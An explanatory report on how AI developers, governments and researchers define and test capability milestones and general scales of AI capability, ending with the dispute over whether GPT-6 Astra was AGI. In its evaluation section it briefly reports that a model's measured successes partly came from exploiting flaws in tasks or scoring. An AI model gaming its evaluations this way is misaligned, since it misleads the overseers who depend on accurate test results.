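# Shared capability milestones for AI developers

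## What is a shared capability milestone, and what is it for?

A shared capability milestone is a description of something an AI system can do that several AI developers, governments or forecasters agree to use. It must be precise enough that people can observe when a system reaches it and record the date. Few milestones meet that description today. Companies, officials and forecasters mostly describe progress in their own terms, so two people who disagree about when "human-level AI" will arrive may have different systems in mind. Shared milestones would let them describe where current systems stand, compare forecasts, and agree in advance which capabilities should require a company or government to act.

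The best-known candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as a system as capable as people across most cognitive work. It works badly as a milestone, and its history helps explain why.

### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, but it spread through a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. The book was about machines with broad abilities at or above the human level, and the editors wanted a less controversial title than their working one, "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells the story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, and learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. "Strong AI" was the obvious alternative, but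 it implied that existing programs were weak, which was a poor description of the chess computer Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel thought the new term was imperfect too, because no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has an entirely clear idea of what intelligence is.

The meaning of "AGI" has shifted since then. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) distinguishes the range of tasks a system can attempt from how well it does them, which people now conflate. The Levels of AGI proposal uses these as the two axes of its grid. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks. The first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI was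 already here. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, still doesn't call a system AGI if it has to train on the whole internet first. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model Astra might be AGI, or close to it, there was no agreed test for the claim.

Three related terms often come up alongside AGI. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, however it works inside. Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every field, a definition the introductory site AISafety.info takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little or no human work. None of these has to arrive together with AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *AGI is not a milestone* that the world could have AGI while still being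 far from recursive self-improvement, or the reverse.

### Capability, tendency and risk

A capability is what an AI system can do when properly prompted and equipped. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", and the conditions matter a surprising amount. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical version of the idea, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this view, competence differs from performance, as when a student knows the answer but leaves the page blank. A genuine success is therefore decent evidence of a capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing, since the prompt may have been poor or the model may have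 refused.

Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an AI system with strong communication skills and little inclination to manipulate, which will succeed less often at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. The same paper measures risk aversion with questions such as whether the system would prefer a certain $10, an even chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. More ability generally helps with a task, but a system can be too cautious or too reckless for it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore compares a system's answers with an acceptable interval on a scale from −3 to +3, whereas an ability test would need only a minimum score. Alignment, the disposition of a system to use its capabilities as people intend, is a propensity, so a capability milestone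 gives no information about it.

A shared capability milestone also does not measure risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the standard definition of risk, the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Both depend on much besides the model, including who can use it, what safeguards surround it and what it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish a system's capability from the power people grant it, for example by letting it order materials or direct experiments. Some industries regulate risk directly. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet produce a similar estimate that others would trust for a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of the day), so developers mostly track capabilities as a proxy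 for risk.

### How developers build and test a model

Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text and other data. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, a neural network learns to predict that data. Its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, are adjusted slightly in response to each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text that the developer held back, so a lower loss is better.

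Post-training then turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs correctly. Finally, the developer adds a harness, which some researchers call scaffolding. This is software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The model and harness together make up the system that people use.

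Capability can improve at any of these stages. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in the year after January 2025 came increasingly from post-training and extra computing power during use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger pretraining runs. A milestone that tracks only one stage can therefore miss progress made at another.

Testing usually starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tester must then decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Elicitation covers prompts, tools, the harness, sometimes further training, and the budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). These choices can change a score greatly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising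 the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top budget, so the higher score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A tester can also inflate a model's score by adjusting prompts on the same questions used for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten government members, calls this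 one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the rest, kept unseen, for the reported result.

### Turning a vague milestone into a testable one

A loosely worded milestone can be met by something it wasn't meant to cover. "An AI publishes a book" came true in 1984, when the program Racter produced *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a volume of near-nonsense that interested people because a computer had written it. "AI can do research" is also too loose, because a model that tidies a bibliography does research in some sense, and a sceptic can always reply that real research is something more.

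Testing the claim requires specifying at least five missing details. The numbers here are arbitrary, and another panel could reasonably choose others.

| What to name | One way to fill it in | What goes wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 100 unpublished machine-learning problems, each of which took an experienced researcher about a week | The developer picks short problems, or ones the model saw in training |
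| Success rate | 60 of the 100, with one attempt at each | A single lucky result counts as arrival |
| Budget | $2,000 of computing and seven days per problem | Two testers get different answers from the same model |
| Harness | The strongest the developer can offer, with a full public description and no internet access | A weak harness hides the capability, or the model looks up the answer |
| Judge | Three outside researchers, who compare the work with the human's without knowing which is which | The developer marks its own work |

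The milestone is now met when an AI system, working alone within that budget and harness, matches or beats the human researcher's result on at least 60 of the 100 problems, in the opinion of most of the judges. People can still dislike this milestone, but they can find out whether and when a system has met it.

Allowing only "one attempt at each" problem makes the milestone much harder to reach. Suppose a system succeeds one time in five on every problem. If it may try ten times and keep its best result, and the tries are independent, it solves a problem with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. It would pass the milestone easily with ten attempts per problem but fall far short with one. The number of problems matters too. With 100 problems, a system whose true success rate is 55% will reach 60 by luck nearly one time in five, so a careful panel would want more problems or a second, fresh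 set before announcing a result.

A precise test needs problems that judges can compare, which favours tidy questions with a clear result and leaves out much of what a good researcher does, such as noticing which question deserves a year of work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring similarly draws testers towards whatever a machine can mark. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Passing the research test would be good evidence that a system can solve week-long machine-learning problems, but weaker evidence that it can do research more generally.

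### Scales, thresholds and common limits

A milestone marks one point, while a scale is an ordered set of levels on which people can place any system. The research example becomes a scale if the panel adds problems that take a day, a month and a year. A threshold is a point on a scale at which a developer or government has promised to act, for example by tightening security or delaying a release. The same test result can therefore be a threshold for one company but not for another that has made no such promise.

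A common limit goes further, because it is a threshold that several developers agree not to cross until they have met a stated safety condition. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using pretraining loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Under the proposal, developers would stay below common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted and assessed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Developers would therefore need to agree on both the capability limits and the safety milestone.

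### Why one milestone rarely does all three jobs

The least demanding use of a shared milestone is to describe what current systems can do. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* refers to a "shared technical language" that would let national and international institutions trust each other's work. For that purpose, it is enough for everyone to apply the same test to current systems. When models begin to get nearly everything right, testers can replace the test with a harder one.

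A forecaster cannot accept the replacement so easily. If one person expects a milestone in 2028 and another expects it in 2040, the test has to mean the same thing in both years for anyone to tell who was right. AGI does not meet this requirement. Musser notes that some older definitions put its arrival several years in the past, while under others current systems still lack essential faculties.

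A milestone meant to trigger precautions has to work early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, stresses that severe biological or cyber risks may take long preparation to address, so developers should set thresholds before they need them. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", describes something obviously important, but it would trigger decisions about precautions late. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it describes the state of the world more than any AI system, and that people could confirm it only after AI had spread through the economy.

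By contrast, a developer knows how much computing a training run will use before it starts, and the European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do, let alone to the harm that might follow, and both Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would use it only as a first filter. Pretraining loss is more closely related to capability, but Pachocki himself says one difficulty is that it is detached from evaluations anyone could act on, and Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game it. Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise: deciding what level of risk is tolerable, using that to help choose the capabilities that matter, and relying mainly on capability tests when the decision comes.

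Attaching consequences to a milestone also changes how people report it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe enormous incentives for companies to declare that they have reached AGI, since valuations, customers and recruits may all depend on it. If crossing a threshold brings delay and expense, a company instead has reason to find that its model falls just short.

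## How do general scales of AI capability work?

A general scale of AI capability rates systems across the whole range of human mental abilities, rather than on a single skill such as chess. It uses several levels or a set of scores instead of a single AGI threshold, so people can describe a system's progress before they agree that it has reached AGI. Google DeepMind has produced two such scales, and OpenAI, a large group of mostly academic researchers, and the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries) have produced one each. The scales differ in which people they compare a system with and in how they treat a system that is very good at some tasks and very poor at others.

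### Depth and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) proposed the earliest of the five scales. The paper was first posted in November 2023 and last revised in September 2025. It examines nine existing definitions of AGI and draws six principles from their strengths and faults.

One principle is that a definition should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, so neither consciousness nor human-like thinking is required. Another is that performance matters as well as generality. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had called the chatbots of 2023 AGI because of their breadth, but Morris and colleagues object that a model that attempts mathematics without being reliably right is not yet AGI. They also make physical skill optional, which removes one of the tests proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, working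 as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. But they do require "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.

The other three principles concern testing. It is enough to show that a system could do a job, even if laws or customs prevent anyone from using it for that job. Test tasks should resemble tasks people value in real life, which may mean dropping some that are easy to score automatically. A definition should also describe stages along a path, an idea taken from the industry levels for self-driving cars.

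A scale with several levels can accommodate different definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version at Level 1, Legg's at about Level 2, and OpenAI's 2018 definition at Level 4. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may just have different levels in mind.

| Level | Performance standard | Narrow systems | General systems, as of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
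| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
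| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who already have the relevant skill, such as people who are literate and fluent in English for a task in English writing. The reference group therefore changes from task to task, and a system that writes better than the average person in the world could still fall short of Competent.

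### Placing two systems on the grid

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It belongs in the narrow column because it does one clearly defined task, and its rating depends only on how well it does that task. Morris and colleagues judge that it outperforms even the best scientists who can work on the problem, which makes it Level 5, or "Superhuman Narrow AI".

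In September 2023, ChatGPT would attempt a wide range of non-physical tasks, so it belongs in the general column. Its row depends on its ratings for individual tasks. Morris and colleagues thought it Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at mathematics, questions where factual accuracy matters, and most other tasks. A general system's overall level is the highest one it reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT was an Emerging AGI. To become a Competent AGI, it would have had to match the median skilled adult on a much broader set of tasks, rather than just write better essays.

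Morris and colleagues acknowledge that these placements are approximate, and one is hard to reconcile with their own rules. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But the comparison should be with people who can draw, and it is much less clear that DALL-E 2 reaches the 90th percentile of working illustrators. They add that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best work. The same system can therefore be placed at two levels, depending on how well it is prompted.

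### Autonomy as a separate choice

A second table in the paper covers how much people let a system do by itself. At autonomy Level 0, a person does everything. At Level 1, the AI is a tool for small sub-tasks, such as checking grammar, and at Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work on request, such as summarising a set of documents. At Level 3, the person and the AI collaborate as equals. At Level 4, the AI leads and the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks, and at Level 5 the AI is a fully autonomous agent.

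Capability "unlocks" these arrangements but doesn't determine which one people should choose. Someone with a perfect self-driving car, for example, might still turn the automation off to teach someone to drive. Morris and colleagues expected an Emerging AGI to be good enough to act as a consultant, but thought full autonomy was likely only with an Exceptional AGI or a superintelligence. Each arrangement also brings its own risks, such as excessive trust in a consultant or an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong goal, so the grid is a poor substitute for danger thresholds.

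### What the grid leaves unmeasured

Morris and colleagues did not build a test. They leave open which tasks should measure generality, how many of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They also leave open whether the people a system is compared with may use tools. They suggest that the fair comparison for a self-driving car is a driver with modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

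Morris and colleagues don't set an exact share of tasks that a system must pass to reach a level, and the share chosen can change a system's rating. In one place they require a system to meet the standard on "most" tasks, and in another they expect the eventual share to be very high, though probably below 100%. Suppose a future panel agrees on 100 tasks and a system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on 80 of them. The system is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still an Emerging AGI if the panel requires 90.

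"Levels of AGI" suggests that showing a system is not an AGI at some level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Today's systems are so uneven that a determined sceptic will nearly always find a few such tasks. The paper proposes a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter in practice. A changing benchmark is better suited to describing current systems than to forecasting, which needs a fixed test.

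### From one level to a profile

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026, and three of the 2023 authors, Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, took part. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, try to specify what "general" should cover. Their list has ten faculties, taken from research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
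- generation, meaning the production of text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting distraction

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties at once. An appendix divides each faculty further. Memory, for instance, includes remembering facts, events and skills, remembering to do something later, and forgetting outdated information.

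The proposed assessment has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each of the ten faculties, varying in format and difficulty. The tasks should stay private so that no model trains on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, and show the ten results side by side as a "cognitive profile".

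Burnell and colleagues offer only rough interpretations of these profiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample and should do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The paper profiles only invented systems.

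The newer framework adds a list of abilities, a procedure and a defined comparison group to what the 2023 grid offered. The group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, which changes what a percentile means. For example, the framework lists legal knowledge under memory, and the median adult in this sample knows little law. A system could easily beat that person and still be far below the median lawyer, who is the relevant comparison on the 2023 grid. "Better than half of people" is therefore an easier standard in the newer framework for any specialised skill, and a 2026 profile does not translate directly into the 2023 levels.

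Many of the necessary tests did not exist. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post published with the paper, announced a public contest to build them on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The contest covered the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each category and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and results were due on 1 June. A month is a short time to design a good psychological test, and a winning entry would still need the human sample and the outside audit.

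### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale describes kinds of product more than amounts of ability. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* reported the scale in July 2024, after the company had shown it to staff. Level 1, chatbots, covers AI that can hold a conversation. Level 2, reasoners, covers systems that do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Level 3, agents, covers systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user. Level 4 is innovators, and Level 5, organizations, covers AI that can do the work of an entire organization. OpenAI's executives placed the company at Level 1 but close to reaching Level 2. They and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and considered them a work in progress.

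The levels' names are easy to remember, but their public descriptions are too vague to test. Bloomberg describes Level 4 as AI that can come up with new innovations, while Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definition as AI that can "aid in invention", which would also include a spreadsheet. Axios also pointed out that "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI was.

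It is unclear where AGI falls on this scale, as Goldman (2024) notes in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a LessWrong post, argues that the upper levels already describe superintelligence. Even Level 2 might qualify under Nick Bostrom's definitions, which count a mind like a human one but much faster as a form of superintelligence.

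Systems may not pass the stages in order, either. AlphaFold, for example, helps scientists make discoveries but cannot hold a conversation. The two companies also disagree about where autonomy belongs on the scale. OpenAI puts agents in the middle, below innovators, whereas Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy only near the top of theirs.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) produce a single number, which the other designs avoid. They count a system as AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it (16 in one standard version) and many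 narrow abilities below those. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory broad abilities and built their ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth ten points, which the paper divides among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's mental states are worth two each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules are worth one each. GPT-5 scored seven in this domain, losing two points on induction and one on adaptation. The full results were as follows.

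| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, but the uneven pattern they show is still relevant. The project's site, where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the definition, gives scores only for those two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the old table in November 2026. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, so it could not retain what a user had told it the day before.

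*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the paper's authors, optimistically took the total to mean that AI was already halfway to AGI, with mostly ordinary research and engineering left to do. That may have been a fair guess about the research, but the score can't establish it, because it counts skills and the last points could be far harder to gain than the first.

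### Ratings by a panel of experts

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025 for policymakers who do not follow benchmarks. The indicators consist of nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at Level 5 AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability that the scale covers. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters behind the scales, and another 25 people reviewed them. The experts used test results where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere.

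The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024 at Level 3 in language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates AI at Level 2 in social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. The narrow spread is weak evidence about AI because the experts deliberately put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained on the upper ones, so current systems were bound to land near the middle.

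The levels also don't line up between scales. On the knowledge scale, the problem of models inventing facts is solved at Level 5, but on the metacognition scale, systems are expected to evaluate their own knowledge critically at Level 3. The OECD acknowledges that this may need fixing. The rule for awarding a level is also inconsistent between documents. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described, whereas the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* refers to all of them.

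The OECD suggests that Level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This would be a peculiar definition of AGI for two reasons. First, it includes robotic abilities, which the designs from DeepMind and from Hendrycks and colleagues either make optional or leave out. An AI that reasoned better than every scientist would fail if it could not work in a cluttered kitchen. Second, the ratings describe the best AI of any type. For creativity, the experts cited AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, as a Level 3 system, and put typical language models at Level 2. Nine different systems could therefore one day reach Level 5 on one scale each without any of them being general. A test for AGI based on the indicators would have to require a single system to reach Level 5 on all nine scales.

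These scales are better suited to work and education, the OECD's main interest. A later OECD paper (2026) compares the AI profile with the abilities different occupations need, and finds that current systems come closest to meeting the needs of routine information processing and administrative work. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD conceded that the ratings needed updating for the systems of 2025 and promised to update them in early 2026.

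### Which people, and who decides?

| Design | Human reference group | How it treats uneven abilities | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues | For each task, adults who have the skill; unskilled people at Level 1 | A level applies once a system reaches it on "most" tasks | Nobody in particular; the authors offer approximate placements |
| Cognitive framework, by Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | Keeps ten results separate | Testers, with an independent audit |
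| OpenAI's five stages | A person with a doctorate and no tools at Level 2; otherwise unclear | No public rule | OpenAI's leaders |
| AGI score, by Hendrycks and colleagues | A "well-educated adult", with no sample of people tested | Adds up ten equal domains | Anyone, by hand |
| AI Capability Indicators, by the OECD | Average people on some scales, experts on others | Keeps nine ratings separate | A panel of experts |

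Only Burnell and colleagues propose to measure how people perform on the whole set of tests. They criticise earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust human comparisons, and the criticism seems right. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score below 100%, but nobody can know how far below without testing a sample of them.

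Hendrycks and colleagues wanted their definition to outlast any fixed set of questions, so they describe tasks, give examples, and invite anyone to grade systems with the best tests available at the time. Different graders can then publish different scores for the same model, and readers decide whose judgement is reasonable. The process is open, but its scores are a weak basis for a limit that determines when a company can release a model. OpenAI's stages have the opposite problem, because OpenAI itself decides whether it has reached the next stage and benefits from announcing that it has.

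### Combining uneven abilities

An example from Hendrycks and colleagues shows how the designs differ. A system has full marks in nine domains and zero for storing long-term memories. Its total score is 90%, yet it has a kind of amnesia and cannot build on last week's work. On the 2026 profile, it falls below the human median in memory, so it does not match people in every domain. Its rating on the 2023 grid would depend on how many of the test tasks need memory, and nobody has chosen those tasks.

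In an ordinary average, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that real abilities depend on each other, so a serious weakness should pull down the whole score. He uses a family of averages that raise each score to a power *p*, take the ordinary mean, and then take the *p*-th root. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 the result becomes the geometric mean, which penalizes low scores more, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes them more still. For a system that scores 100 and 25 in two abilities, the three results are 62.5, 50 and 40. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1. On that measure GPT-5 falls from 58% (the total in circulation at the time) to 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

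The objection is persuasive, but the replacement is very sensitive to scores at or near zero. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number is used. For GPT-5's published profile, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, and a floor of 1% gives about 39%. No memory test is accurate enough to tell those two floors apart. The final score also depends heavily on one domain. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 3 points out of 10 would lift the ordinary total from 57% to 60%, and Fourati's measure from about 23% to about 54%. Perhaps a first working memory is worth that much, but this is an assumption built into the formula.

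Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. The similarity is weak support because percentages on two different tests have no common unit, and the scores would not have been close if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

Another remedy is to weight the domains unequally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that giving each of the ten domains 10% amounts to a strong claim that they all matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing is missing something essential. He would base the weights mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, adjusted for which abilities others depend on. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning; 13% each for general knowledge and mathematics;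 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing; 8% each for vision and hearing; 7% for each of the two long-term memory domains; and 6% for speed.

However, those weights give GPT-5's published profile a total of about 64%, seven points more than equal weighting. Memory storage, the gap Reynolds complains about, counts for less because he splits a single human ability into storage and retrieval and divides its weight between them. Better-motivated weights can therefore make a system with poor memory storage look more general. Reynolds does not present his numbers as final, and he recommends publishing both totals with a range. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. They call their weights one of many possible configurations, warn that the total could mislead, and recommend reporting the profile with it. Because the total depends so much on the method, the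 profile is more useful than the total.

### Testing once, and testing with tools

Reynolds also objects to scoring a system from a single test. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow in a fresh session. He would repeat the tests after one day, three days and a week, with reworded questions and without aids such as search. Three indices would then measure whether the system's pattern of strengths persists, whether it retains what it learned, and whether it corrects its mistakes over several attempts. The combined score is the cube root of their product, so a system with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets only about 0.55.

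For today's models, the waiting may matter less than he implies. A model with fixed weights keeps its reasoning ability overnight, but a fresh session lacks the text it was working from, so the delay mainly tests memory. Hendrycks and colleagues already cover some of this, since their storage tasks include recalling yesterday's conversation. They also advise graders to reword questions in case a developer has trained on the originals, but they don't call for retesting all ten domains over time.

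Researchers disagree more deeply about whether to test a system without its aids. Reynolds would score it under minimal or degraded conditions, because otherwise the tester may credit the model with what its database does. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly call long context windows and external search "contortions" that hide a missing memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They acknowledge that looking up a historical date shows only that a system can search, not that it remembers, and partly address this by giving the human participants the same tools. A model with a good external notebook could therefore get a respectable memory score in one framework and a score close to zero in another, without either tester making an error.

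## Why could nobody settle whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, had both said that AGI had arrived. Others disagreed after looking at the same results. Further results did little to resolve the disagreement because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as AGI.

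### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and that Astra might be the model people later credited with it. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". But he let readers decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is vaguer than the company's 2018 wording about economically valuable work.

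Brockman was more tentative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, chief executive Sam Altman had said about a week earlier that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company 80% of the way there. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept.

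Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter. He wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra, and promised 400,000 more Nvidia processors (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that he didn't mention this definition in September. Nobody had used Astra to build such a company. TechSpot reports that on a recent earnings call Huang had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which seems inconsistent with calling the intelligence general.

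The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus was right about the post, but his own choice of test was also open to question.

### Looking for a test afterwards

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* on 10 September 2026. The paper found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It tried to fill that gap by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

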